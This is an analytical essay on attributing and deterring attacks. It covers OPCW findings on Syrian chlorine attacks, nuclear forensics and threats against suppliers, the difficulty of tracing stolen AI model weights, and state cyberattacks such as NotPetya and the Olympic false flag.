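On the evening of 1 October 2016, a yellow gas cylinder hit a cave system near Kafr Zeita, a rebel-held town north of Hama. It released chlorine about 300 metres from an underground hospital. Nobody died, but investigators identified 62 people with symptoms, 35 of whom received hospital treatment. The OPCW (2026) concludes that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama airbase dropped the cylinder. Its investigators drew on 53 witness statements, 13 samples and more than 15,600 files.

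Most of the delay came before the team began investigating. The OPCW obtained the cylinder in April 2017, but its fact-finding mission did not report until January 2022, and the team opened its own investigation in March 2024. The team then took 21 months to identify the perpetrator.

The markings on the cylinder show that a Chinese company made it in 2001 to hold 160 kilograms of chlorine. To test whether chlorine had escaped, the team took 12 new samples. Rust from the neck contained seven times as much chloride as rust from the body, as one would expect if gas had rushed out of the top. Chemists also found a compound that forms when reactive chlorine meets this type of paint, at a level 21 times higher near the neck than on the body.

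Bleach can produce the same compound, so the paint alone did not prove that the cylinder had released chlorine gas. The broken brass valve provided stronger evidence. Chlorine gas draws the zinc out of brass and leaves a red-brown layer of copper, and photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show that colour on the valve. In laboratory tests, chlorine gas turned brass red-brown within 30 minutes, while bleach turned it black-green and hydrochloric acid caused only slight browning in a day.

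Assad's government had denied using chemical weapons, and the team examined whether someone had staged the attack to incriminate it. A forger could have brought in an empty commercial cylinder and faked the evidence. This would have required several chemicals to reproduce the traces, in the right concentrations from the cylinder's neck to its body, and a way to burst the steel without leaving explosive residue.

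The Kafr Zeita cylinder still had a red-brown colour, which soon disappears under corrosion. On a similar cylinder at Saraqib in 2018, it had gone within 14 days. The Kafr Zeita cylinder must therefore have released its gas recently, and the team knew of no other recent chlorine attack nearby that had involved a cylinder. This was evidence against the possibility that someone had brought the cylinder in from an earlier attack.

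The cylinder's design was also evidence against a forgery. It had sat in a metal cradle with fins, which nobody had documented before but which later became standard in the government's chlorine attacks. A forger would probably have copied a weapon the government was already known to use. Investigators could not have made this argument in 2016, so the delay helped them in this respect.

The damage to the cylinder makes it very unlikely that someone released fresh chlorine from it on the spot. A ballistics expert calculated that it had hit rocky ground at about 120 metres per second. The sides of the valley are at most 30 metres high, and an object falling that far reaches only about 24 metres per second. Another expert ran more than 40,000 simulated drops from aircraft and found that a slow helicopter could have caused the damage from about 800 metres, and a fast one from about 550. An aeroplane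 would have had to fly unusually slowly and no higher than 150 metres. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter.

The team found the helicopter's base largely by elimination, which worked because so few parties could have flown the mission. The rebels had no piloted aircraft. Of the 13 airbases within range, they held six, and a seventh was too close to the front line. Satellite images showed the right type of helicopter, the Mi-8/17, at only four of the other six. Witnesses, including at least five spotters who watched for aircraft and warned people of attacks, pointed to one of those four, Hama.

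Syria cooperated with the team for the first time in this investigation. In September 2025 the new authorities handed over documents that included flight records for Hama, but those records list no matching helicopter flight. Experts told the team that the air force might have left a chemical mission out of its records. That is plausible, but it means the records could hardly have cleared the air force.

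The team's evidence had other gaps. Russia also flew Mi-8/17s in Syria, and the team ruled out Russia because it found nothing pointing to Russian involvement. It could not authenticate recordings supposedly of the pilot's radio traffic, and security and logistical problems kept it from visiting Kafr Zeita. Documents and at least one witness indicated that an elite unit called the Tiger Forces controlled the helicopters, but the team could not establish who had ordered this attack. The evidence that an aircraft dropped chlorine is very strong. The evidence against the Syrian air force is also strong, partly because the attack fits a pattern of similar ones, but the evidence against any particular officer is much weaker.

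### The dispute over Douma

The team's most disputed finding concerns Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. On 7 April 2018, 43 people died there after an attack. Investigators found one yellow cylinder on a roof terrace, above a hole in the concrete, and another on a bed in a different building. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

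Two months later, somebody leaked an assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had examined the cylinders in Syria. He thought someone had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Other leaked documents showed that a second inspector had objected that changes to a draft report overstated the evidence for chlorine. They also showed that toxicologists had told the OPCW early on that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine. Russia and Syria used the leaks to argue that rebels had staged the attack.

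The OPCW replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. It said that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding mission, which his defenders dispute, and that he had lacked access to much of its evidence. The second inspector had left before the OPCW did most of the analysis. This could explain why early assessments differed from the final report, but Henderson's exact role doesn't affect whether a falling cylinder could have made the hole in the roof.

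The Investigation and Identification Team addressed that question more directly. It commissioned new analyses and simulations, considered 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples, and examined whether the scene could have been staged. In January 2023 it concluded that at least one Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders. The Kafr Zeita investigation adds some support, because it documents a very similar weapon from 18 months before the attack.

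The case for a helicopter attack is now much stronger than the case for staging, but outsiders can't check all the evidence for it. The team normally classifies information from outside sources at the OPCW's highest level of confidentiality, partly to protect witnesses. That makes it easier for a government to keep rejecting a finding it dislikes.

### What punishment followed

Both military strikes on Syria came before an international finding, so the governments that launched them had to rely on their own intelligence. On 7 April 2017, three days after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase that it said the aircraft had come from. The joint investigation blamed Syria more than six months later. On 14 April 2018, a week after Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites that they linked to the chemical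 weapons programme, as the OPCW's fact-finding mission was just arriving in Damascus.

The other penalties were slower:

- **Sanctions.** In April 2017 the United States blacklisted 271 employees of the Syrian agency behind the weapons. The European Union also sanctioned officials and scientists.
- **Loss of rights at the OPCW.** In April 2021, after the report on Ltamenah, the treaty's members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office. In November 2023 they recommended restrictions on exports that could help its chemical weapons programme.
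- **Arrest warrants.** French judges issued a warrant for Assad over Ghouta in November 2023. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he had been a serving head of state at the time. Judges then issued a new one, but Assad lives in Russia.
- **Trials in Syria.** The new government has promised to prosecute those responsible. Deeb (2026), in *Syria chemical weapons partnership could strengthen accountability, center says*, reports that it now takes part in an international partnership against impunity for chemical attacks.

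The OPCW is passing evidence to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors. But proof that an air force was responsible may not be enough to convict one of its officers. In *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, Abdulghany (2026) argues that prosecutors in Syria should charge a detainee over chemical weapons only when they can identify a specific incident and have evidence for the charge. At Kafr Zeita they would have the incident but would still need to show what the accused had ordered or done.

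### Whether the threat deterred

The American threat in 2013 led Assad to give up most of his declared weapons, but it did not stop the attacks. The first chlorine attack that investigators later attributed to his government came eight months after Ghouta. His forces used chlorine at Saraqib within ten months of the 2017 strike and at Douma within a year.

Investigators have not attributed any sarin attack to the Syrian government after the 2017 strike. But they also attributed none to it in 2014, 2015 or 2016, when there were no strikes, so a year without one is weak evidence that the strike deterred Assad. He may have given up sarin because its use had provoked the United States, while continuing to use chlorine.

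The 2018 strike looks more effective, because UN and OPCW investigators have not confirmed any government chemical attack since Douma. The government still had a reason to use chlorine in 2019 and early 2020, when it fought a major offensive in Idlib, in the north-west, against the kind of entrenched opponents it had gassed before. But by then it was winning with conventional weapons and Russian air support, and a ceasefire in March 2020 ended most of the heavy fighting. The record may also be incomplete. The United States accused Syria of using chlorine in May 2019, and in March 2026 the OPCW was still asking for information about that incident and preparing a report on 16 others.

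The threat of such strikes may have been too weak to deter earlier attacks. The rebels in Douma agreed to leave within about a day of the attack, which gave the government a town it had besieged for years. In the strikes, the government lost three sites that it had had time to evacuate. For a government fighting to survive, the benefit of an attack could easily exceed a penalty of that size, even if punishment was certain.

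Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the strikes and investigations, because an attack a commander decided against leaves no evidence. The clearest hint that a stronger threat can work is that Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, after the coalition had threatened severe retaliation. Historians disagree about how much the threat mattered, since the ground war lasted only 100 hours and Iraq's army was collapsing.

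Individual commanders had even less reason to fear punishment. Iraq tried al-Majid, and Syria can now prepare its own trials, only because the governments that protected the perpetrators fell. Neither government fell as punishment for using gas. An officer planning a chlorine attack in 2016 would have worried about a trial only if he had foreseen that Assad would flee eight years later.

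## Nuclear forensics and the threat to hold suppliers responsible

A terrorist group that destroyed a city with a nuclear bomb might have no territory to strike and no wish to survive, so a threat to punish it would probably not work. The United States has therefore also threatened whoever supplies such a group. Making highly enriched uranium or plutonium takes an industry that only states have built, and states have plenty to lose. For this threat to work, investigators must be able to trace the material in an exploded bomb to its country of origin.

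### The threat

When North Korea announced its first nuclear test in October 2006, President George W. Bush warned that the United States would hold it "fully accountable" for the consequences if it passed nuclear weapons or material to other states or to non-state groups (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 2006). By 2010 the Obama administration was applying the phrase to any state or group that helped terrorists get or use weapons of mass destruction, whether with money, expertise or a safe haven.

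The phrase is deliberately vague. Robert Litwak's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (2016) notes that it threatens retaliation without committing the United States to any particular response. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror*, an article on deterring anonymous attacks, recommends this kind of ambiguity because attribution may not deter and the possible cases vary widely.

Congress put the reasoning into law in February 2010. The *Nuclear Forensics and Attribution Act* (2010) says that a well-known ability to identify the source of nuclear material could deter people from supplying it and push governments to guard their stores better. Later administrations kept the idea. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) says that forensics provides "the scientific basis to hold such states accountable", but that the tools need more investment.

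### What the laboratory measures

Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different masses, and their proportions depend on how the material was made. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, while bomb designers usually want around 90%. A little uranium-236 shows that the uranium has been in a reactor. In plutonium, the share of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, and weapons-grade plutonium has less than about 7%. Impurities give further clues because they come from the ore, the chemicals and the factory's equipment.

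Investigators used the isotope method in a recent criminal case. In 2022 Takeshi Ebisawa, a Japanese gang leader, and two accomplices met an undercover agent in Thailand and offered nuclear material for sale to a supposed Iranian general. Thai authorities helped seize the samples, and according to the Department of Justice, an American laboratory found that they contained weapons-grade plutonium. Ebisawa pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 20 years in prison (IRS, *Foreign national sentenced to 20 years in prison*) for trafficking that also included drugs and firearms. The isotope analysis established the plutonium's grade, but the evidence against Ebisawa came from the undercover operation.

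A laboratory can also work out when someone last purified the material. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again. If *R* is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the age in years is

*t* = 14.3 × log₂(1 + *R*)

Suppose *R* is 0.62. For every 100 atoms of plutonium-241 that remain, 62 have decayed, so there were 162 at the start. The logarithm of 1.62 to base 2 is 0.696, so 0.696 half-lives of 14.3 years have passed, or 9.95 years. Americium-241 also decays, but so slowly that correcting for it adds less than a month. The material is therefore about ten years old, and a plant that closed twelve years ago can't have purified it.

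The calculation assumes that purification removed all the americium. If the chemists left behind 5 americium atoms for every 100 atoms of plutonium-241, the true age is about nine years. Laboratories can check for this by calculating the age again from a second pair of isotopes with a different decay rate, since the two ages would usually differ if purification was incomplete. A supplier could make the plutonium appear younger by purifying it again, but this would not change the proportions of its plutonium isotopes.

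These measurements narrow down the type of reactor or process. To identify a particular plant, investigators usually need samples or records from it for comparison. Congress noted in the 2010 act that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has access to some samples. It also noted that some countries keep their own collections, but that many restrict access for security reasons. A suspect state may therefore control the samples that would incriminate it. This form of attribution also depends partly on verification, since some reference samples exist only because of earlier inspections.

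The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) concludes that a complete world collection is impossible, and that it is unnecessary because analysts who understood a production process well enough might be able to predict what its products look like.

Bomb debris is harder to interpret than seized material. The explosion changes the mixture of isotopes and scatters it among soil and rubble, so analysts have to work backwards to the original fuel and the design of the bomb. Many of the new isotopes decay quickly, so some evidence disappears if collectors are slow. Collectors decide where to sample using a forecast of where the fallout went, which is least reliable in the first hours. The National Academies warn that poor samples weaken every later step. Their report recommends that the military collection team always include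 a technical expert from the Department of Energy, which was optional at the time.

### How well it works

Published exercises suggest that laboratories are good at dating uranium. *The application of radiochronometry during the 4th collaborative materials exercise* (2018) describes one in which ten laboratories from around the world examined three samples of low-enriched uranium oxide and produced 12 results using three different decay clocks. The vast majority of the results agreed with each other and with the known history of the samples. *Radiochronometry in the CMX-4 Exercise* adds that two independent clocks gave matching ages, which supports the assumption that purification had removed the earlier decay products.

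The latest exercise in the series ended in May 2026. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026), which helped run it, 27 laboratories analysed four uranium-bearing materials from two fictional crime scenes and reported after 24 hours, one week and two months. The organisers keep each laboratory's results anonymous so that participants can learn from their mistakes, and PNNL's account gives no overall score. The exercise used intact material, so it did not test whether laboratories could analyse debris from a nuclear explosion in a city.

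The best public evidence on debris analysis is the National Academies' assessment of the American programme. In 2010 the Academies found substantial capabilities that did not yet amount to a working operation. By 2021 the techniques had improved and the analysis had become faster, but most areas were still short of resources. The committee met only a few people in the programme who could explain what a working system should look like and how its parts should fit together. The organisers of Pathfinder, an exercise in August 2019, had planned to test the whole post-detonation process but had to scale the exercise down.

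Part of the trouble was that governments lost interest. The 2010 act set up a national centre for nuclear forensics within the Department of Homeland Security. The department stopped recruiting students to its forensics fellowship in 2015, partly on the grounds that it had met its target. The first Trump administration then shifted its attention to rivalry with China and Russia, and the National Academies say the department's leaders "effectively abdicated" the centre's responsibilities. Its staff went back to their own agencies or took other jobs. In January 2021 a presidential memorandum began moving the leading role to the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency. The Department of Energy's budget request for 2027 still lists forensics among that agency's work.

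Laboratories can describe seized uranium well, but whether they can identify the plant it came from depends on what they have to compare it with. There is little public evidence that they could do either using debris from a real attack.

### Identifying the terrorists first

In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that a state couldn't use a terrorist group to hide its role in a nuclear attack, even if isotopic analysis was inconclusive. Since there has never been a nuclear terrorist attack, they studied a decade of conventional attacks in the Global Terrorism Database.

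Deadlier attacks were more often traced to the group behind them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) reports that the group was identified in 40% of attacks that killed fewer than five people and 73% of those that killed more than 100. The rate was 97% for attacks that killed at least ten people on the territory of the United States or a major ally.

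Lieber and Press explain the pattern by arguing that governments devote more resources to finding the culprits when more people have died. In their *International Security* policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, they credit the 97% to intercepted phone calls, computer surveillance, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. They accept that nuclear forensics has gaps worth fixing. Officials who want a bigger forensics budget have an incentive to publicize those gaps, but Lieber and Press want American officials to stop lamenting them in public, because an enemy who hears the complaints may overestimate the chance of staying anonymous.

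*The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a post by Lieber and Press, shows that the 97% attribution rate is based on 36 attacks out of 37. If those attacks were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. A reader of the post asked how many attributions relied on the groups' own admissions. This matters because terrorists often want credit for a conventional attack, while a group protecting a nuclear supplier would have good reason to keep quiet. Press pointed out that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before al-Qaeda claimed them.

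The bigger limitation is that the statistics cover terrorist groups, not the states behind them. Lieber and Press argue that the sponsor could be identified because there would be few suspects. Few countries sponsor terrorism, and most terrorist groups have only one or two sponsors. Of the sponsors they counted in 2013, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A leader would also want to give a bomb to a trusted and competent group, and such a group would usually have well-known ties to the leader's government. Pakistan, for example, would be very unlikely to entrust its future to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors.

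This argument is strong for a deliberate gift from a sponsor to its usual partner. With the regime's survival at stake, the expected penalty would be enormous even if attribution were much less reliable than 97%. But the list of suspects grows if the supplier had another motive or didn't intend to supply anything. Litwak's three leading suspects after a nuclear explosion in a city would be Pakistan, Russia and North Korea. He includes North Korea because it might sell a weapon for cash, and Russia because terrorists might steal from its vast stocks.

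### Stolen material and doubtful evidence

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that a state is very unlikely to hand over a bomb, but thinks this was already fairly obvious and considers theft of material a much more realistic danger. In 2013 the world had about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's rough measure of what one bomb takes is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form, about 0.002% of that stock. Christine Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, adds that the material might come from an individual, such as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, whose network sold nuclear technology abroad.

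After a theft, forensics could correctly identify the country that made the uranium without identifying anyone who wanted the attack. Michael Levi, in a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, therefore treats deterring deliberate transfers and encouraging better security as separate problems. The threat to hold suppliers accountable might encourage better security, since a government that fears blame has a reason to lock up its material. But it is doubtful that the United States would bomb Russia or Pakistan, both nuclear powers, because a guard took a bribe. Litwak calls the treatment of negligent states highly contentious.

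Judging by past cases, such states have little to fear. Litwak notes that the United States designated Pakistan a major non-NATO ally during the scandal over Khan's sales to Libya, Iran and North Korea. North Korea also faced little visible punishment. In April 2008, American officials said publicly that it had helped Syria build a secret reactor, which Israel had bombed the year before. That October, the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism as part of a nuclear deal. This case only partly tested the threat, because the help was with a reactor rather than a bomb and much of it came before Bush's warning.

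Threatening negligent states can also make them less cooperative. A government that expects punishment for losing uranium has a reason to hide the loss, even though an early warning might allow others to recover it. Litwak thinks governments can manage this tension but not remove it. Cooperation has produced more measurable results than threats. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 to 24 between 2010 and the end of 2015, during a series of international summits on nuclear security.

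Leaders might also doubt the evidence. One reader told Press that a government would need more than circumstantial proof before retaliating so destructively, and that a state like Pakistan or Iran might blame a rogue part of its own security forces. Press replied that no sane leader would stake everything on an enemy accepting this excuse. Lieber and Press make a similar point in the original article, quoted in the Wilson Quarterly, when they ask whether Israel's leaders would really hold back from punishing Iran because of "lingering doubts about sponsorship" if Hezbollah had attacked them with a nuclear bomb.

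Leaders would probably act on weak evidence, which makes the threat to punish suppliers credible. But it also makes them more likely to punish the wrong country, especially if the real source was not on their list of suspects. The National Academies value forensics partly because it could prevent a war "against the wrong party". Lieber and Press themselves note that the fear of Iraq giving nuclear weapons to terrorists was a key justification for the 2003 invasion, and Iraq turned out to have no such weapons.

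Nobody knows whether the threat to suppliers has prevented an attack. The absence of nuclear terrorism could be due to the threat, or to no state ever having wanted to try. In the 1950s and 1960s, American intelligence agencies worried that the Soviet Union or China might smuggle a bomb into the United States, but Litwak finds no sign in the available evidence that either seriously considered it.

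### Why a copied model is harder to trace

Few places make highly enriched uranium, though the world has a great deal of it, and it keeps traces of its production that are hard to remove. If someone steals ten kilograms, an inventory can in principle reveal the loss, but copying the file that contains an AI model's parameters leaves the original complete. The copy is identical, and nothing builds up in it, as americium does in plutonium, to show when it was made. A computer may log when the file arrived, but whoever controls the computer can delete the log.

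An investigator who found the file could often identify the model by comparing it with known ones. For an open-weight model, this would point to the developer but leave everyone who had downloaded it as a suspect. Identifying a stolen secret model would narrow the search much more, because few people would have had access to it. But the investigator would need the developer's help to make the comparison, much as a nuclear laboratory needs samples from other countries. Further training can also change the parameters so that the files no longer match exactly.

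After an AI-assisted attack, investigators would often have no model file to examine. The debris of a nuclear bomb contains some of its fuel, whereas a hospital's network may contain only malicious code and a record of commands, because the model stays on the attacker's computer or a rented server. Developers can add identifying signals to a model or its output, but an attacker may be able to remove them.

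Investigators of an AI attack could still use the informants, intercepted messages and police work that Lieber and Press rely on. But they would start with a longer list of suspects, because a person can download a capable model in an afternoon, while a state needs years to build the plants that make bomb material.

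## Cyberattacks by states

States have been breaking into one another's computers since at least the 1990s. The victims have often worked out who did it, but they have had much less success in getting the attackers to stop.

### How investigators identify a state

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that investigators can partly solve a case, contrary to the common idea that they either solve it or fail. They divide the work into three layers. The technical layer covers how the intruders got in and what they did once inside. The operational layer covers the design of the attack and the kind of organisation that could have mounted it. The strategic layer covers who was responsible and why. The answers become less certain from the technical layer to the strategic layer, since a log file can show which flaw the intruders used but rarely shows their motive.

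Attackers leave many technical traces because they reuse servers and code, which are expensive. An investigator who finds a familiar server in a new attack can link that attack to an earlier one. Shared code is stronger evidence when fewer other people could have it. For example, researchers were fairly sure that the makers of the Stuxnet worm had also made a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared modules that were not widely available.

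Investigators also use an attacker's working hours as a clue. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. The officers' software had requested instructions only during Shanghai office hours, with a break for lunch. Attackers can easily fake their working hours or a computer's language settings, so investigators use such clues mainly to support a theory they already have.

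The resources and knowledge an operation requires can rule out suspects. Stuxnet's developers needed obscure details of the equipment in one Iranian plant, and they would have had to test the worm on centrifuges of the same model. Few governments, and probably no private groups, could have done that.

Investigators can sometimes link an attack to a government because one person was careless. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike noticed an intruder who used the name "cpyy", and registration data connected the name to Chen Ping. Photographs that Chen had put online in a folder labelled "office" showed military hats, as well as buildings that the researcher matched to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

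Intelligence agencies can add evidence that can't be found on victims' computers. In 1998 American officials discovered that foreign spies had been copying files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, a case they named Moonlight Maze. Forensic evidence alone did not settle who was responsible, so military investigators also used intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old satellite images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. The combined evidence pointed to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence.

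Officials then have to decide whether to accuse the culprit publicly. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, the US defense secretary, described an attack on Saudi Arabia's state oil company and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without saying that Iran had done it. The 2014 indictment, by contrast, named the five officers, their unit and six victim organisations, though it contained less forensic detail than a report on the same unit that the security company Mandiant had published 15 months earlier. Publishing evidence lets outsiders check and extend it, but it can also expose a source or show attackers which mistake gave them away.

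### A false alarm and a forgery

In February 1998, intruders got into at least 11 US Defense Department systems, just as the United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Gulf in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Officials suspected Iraq because of the timing and because the trail led through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The deputy defense secretary told President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*.

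Investigators corrected the mistake through ordinary police work. In the case, which they called Solar Sunrise, they collected records from Harvard and other places whose machines the intruders had passed through. The owner of one such machine agreed to keep its old logs. According to an FBI document in the National Security Archive's collection, agents intercepted the intruders' data under a court order and, on 25 February, searched the homes of two teenagers in California. Both confessed in front of their parents.

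Ehud Tenenbaum, an older teenager in Israel, had guided them. The Register's *Solar Sunrise hacker 'Analyzer' escapes jail* reports that an Israeli court later gave him six months of community service, a fine of about $18,000 and a suspended prison sentence.

The investigation was fast, taking about three weeks, but an American attack on Iraq seemed imminent during that time. A government determined to retaliate immediately would have attacked a country that had nothing to do with the intrusions.

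Nobody had tried to frame Iraq, but the hackers who attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018 tried to frame North Korea. Their malware paralysed computer systems ahead of the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018). SecurityWeek reported that analysts soon found apparent links to North Korea, Russia and China.

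The best evidence against North Korea was a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in the files they produce. It lists the tools and versions used to build the program. In the part of the malware that erased files, this record exactly matched one from an earlier program by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, checked the record against the rest of the file. The record listed Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from 1998, but the program contained startup code that only the 2010 version produces and referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. Somebody must therefore have copied the record from the Lazarus program. Kaspersky then found another version of the malware in which the attackers had forgotten to forge the record, apparently because they built it in a hurry about 100 minutes after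 striking Olympic hotels.

This discredited the main evidence against North Korea but did not show who had planted the record. *Kaspersky: North Korea framed for Winter Olympics malware* (ITPro, 2018) reported that American intelligence sources were blaming Russian military spies by 26 February, 17 days after the attack. The United States made its formal accusation in October 2020. North Korea was a sensible scapegoat under the formal model of false flags because it attacks often and analysts know its code well.

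Kaspersky exposed the forgery within a month, but this is little evidence of how often forgeries fail, because an attribution based on a successful forgery would look correct.

### NotPetya

The NotPetya worm struck on 27 June 2017. The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), but the worm spread around the world and cost the Danish shipping company Maersk alone $300 million. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. CyberScoop reports estimates of the total cost as high as $10 billion.

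| Date | Response | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2018 | Britain and the United States blame the Russian military | 7½ months |
| 15 March 2018 | The United States imposes sanctions | 8½ months |
| 30 July 2020 | The European Union imposes sanctions | 3 years 1 month |
| 15 October 2020 | An American grand jury indicts six Russian officers | 3 years 3 months |

Britain accused Russia of the 2017 cyberattack, and the United States followed within hours. DW reported that a British minister said the government "judges" the Russian military to have been responsible, a word intelligence agencies use for conclusions they can't prove outright. The White House presented the same conclusion as fact in a four-sentence statement that offered no evidence and promised "international consequences". A reporter for Government Executive asked what those would be, and an official replied,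 "We are not going to forecast our moves" (*White House Threatens 'Consequences' for 2017 Russian Cyberattack*, 2018).

The first consequence was mild. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* lists the GRU (Russia's military intelligence agency) and six of its senior officials as targets of sanctions, which freeze any property they have under US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to deal with them. But the GRU and four of the officials had been under US sanctions since December 2016.

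In Axios' *Treasury Dept. sanctions Russian cyberactors for election meddling* (2018), Brian O'Toole, who had worked on sanctions at the Treasury, said the measures did not change much legally. He thought a joint response with Britain, or sanctions on people close to President Putin, would have hurt more.

The European measures, which covered NotPetya and several other attacks, were the EU's first sanctions for cyberattacks. They imposed travel bans and asset freezes on six people and three organisations, according to *EU imposes first ever cyber sanctions to protect itself from cyber-attacks* (2020), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

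The indictment was the most precise accusation. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* names six members of the GRU's Unit 74455 and sets out the allegations against each. Four allegedly helped write NotPetya, and two of those four allegedly also worked on the Olympics malware. Prosecutors must prove such charges beyond reasonable doubt, a much stricter test than a minister's judgment, but Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a court may never hear the evidence.

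Russia was correctly identified, as far as anyone outside the agencies can tell, and several governments penalized it. The weakness was the size of the penalties. Russia's leaders might well have considered the attack worthwhile even if they had known about all of them in advance.

### Other ways to punish

Governments also expel diplomats, some of whom are spies. The United States expelled 35 Russians in December 2016 over interference in its presidential election, and another ten in April 2021, partly over a large espionage campaign through the software company SolarWinds. Expulsions can disrupt intelligence work for a while, but the other side can retaliate in kind, as Russia did in 2021 by expelling ten Americans.

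Indictments sometimes have a practical effect because the accused risk arrest if they travel abroad, though those who stay in their own country face little risk. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan at the request of the United States, where prosecutors accused him of stealing Covid-19 research for China's Ministry of State Security.

Police can also seize attackers' tools. On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. It blamed both on QTFY, a state-sponsored group employed by a company in Nanjing. The group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate. QScan found and infected vulnerable devices such as home routers and security cameras. QTRouter then passed attacks through them, so an intrusion could seem to come from another country or from near the victim.

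The main users were China's army and Ministry of State Security, according to *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve, DOJ* (Greig, 2026). The disguise did not always work. After an attack on NASA in 2019, investigators traced the internet addresses to locations and email accounts in China. But QTFY also had customers outside the Chinese government and traded malware with freelance hackers, according to *China-Linked Hacking Group Targets Critical Infrastructure* (gHale, 2026). Tracing an attack to QTRouter therefore identifies the tool's owner, but not necessarily who ordered the attack.

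The seizure disabled both platforms immediately, because their software had the domain names built in and could not work without them. But it came roughly eight years after the group began, and after an intrusion into the Senate earlier in 2026. In 2024, the FBI had disrupted two other networks of infected devices used by Chinese state hackers. Seizures don't remove the people who built the tools, and CircleID's *US Seizes Seven Domains Linked to Alleged Chinese Cyber Espionage Operation* leaves open how far the operators can recover.

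### What exposure changed

Exposure often interrupts an operation. After Mandiant published its 2013 report on the Chinese army unit, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after publication. The operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying campaign, dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. Others carried on after exposure, including a group called NetTraveler, which moved its control servers to Hong Kong.

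These interruptions are weak evidence of deterrence. Two of the campaigns that Kaspersky exposed in 2013 shut down even though its reports had not named a suspected country or threatened punishment. Defenders who read such a report can block the servers it lists, so the attackers have to rebuild whether or not they fear a penalty.

The GRU showed little sign of having been deterred. In April 2018, a month after the NotPetya sanctions, members of Unit 74455 allegedly sent deceptive emails to the international and British laboratories investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. In 2019 they allegedly targeted Georgia's parliament and defaced Georgian websites. The U.S. Justice Department's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged for Conspiring to Hack Ukrainian Government* describes later charges over the targeting of 26 NATO countries and attacks before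 Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

Punishing North Korea for cyberattacks has worked no better. In December 2014 the FBI blamed it for wrecking computers at Sony Pictures, less than a month after the attack, and the United States imposed new sanctions in January. North Korean hackers then stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and in 2017 they released WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals. North Korea was already so isolated that further sanctions could do it little more harm.

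Rid and Buchanan had warned in 2014 that states may stop being afraid of getting caught if accusations bring no serious consequences. Repeated accusations could then weaken deterrence by showing attackers how minor the consequences are.

### China and commercial theft

The most promising case for deterrence concerns Chinese theft of trade secrets. After the indictment of the five officers in May 2014, the Obama administration authorized sanctions for cyberattacks, and in August 2015 American newspapers reported that it was preparing to impose them on Chinese companies. On 25 September Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of commercial secrets to help its own companies, but they did not promise to stop ordinary espionage.

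The best-known numbers on what happened next come from *Red Line Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, which had bought Mandiant. FireEye examined 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. These groups were active in more than 60 networks in February 2013, but in fewer than ten in May 2016.

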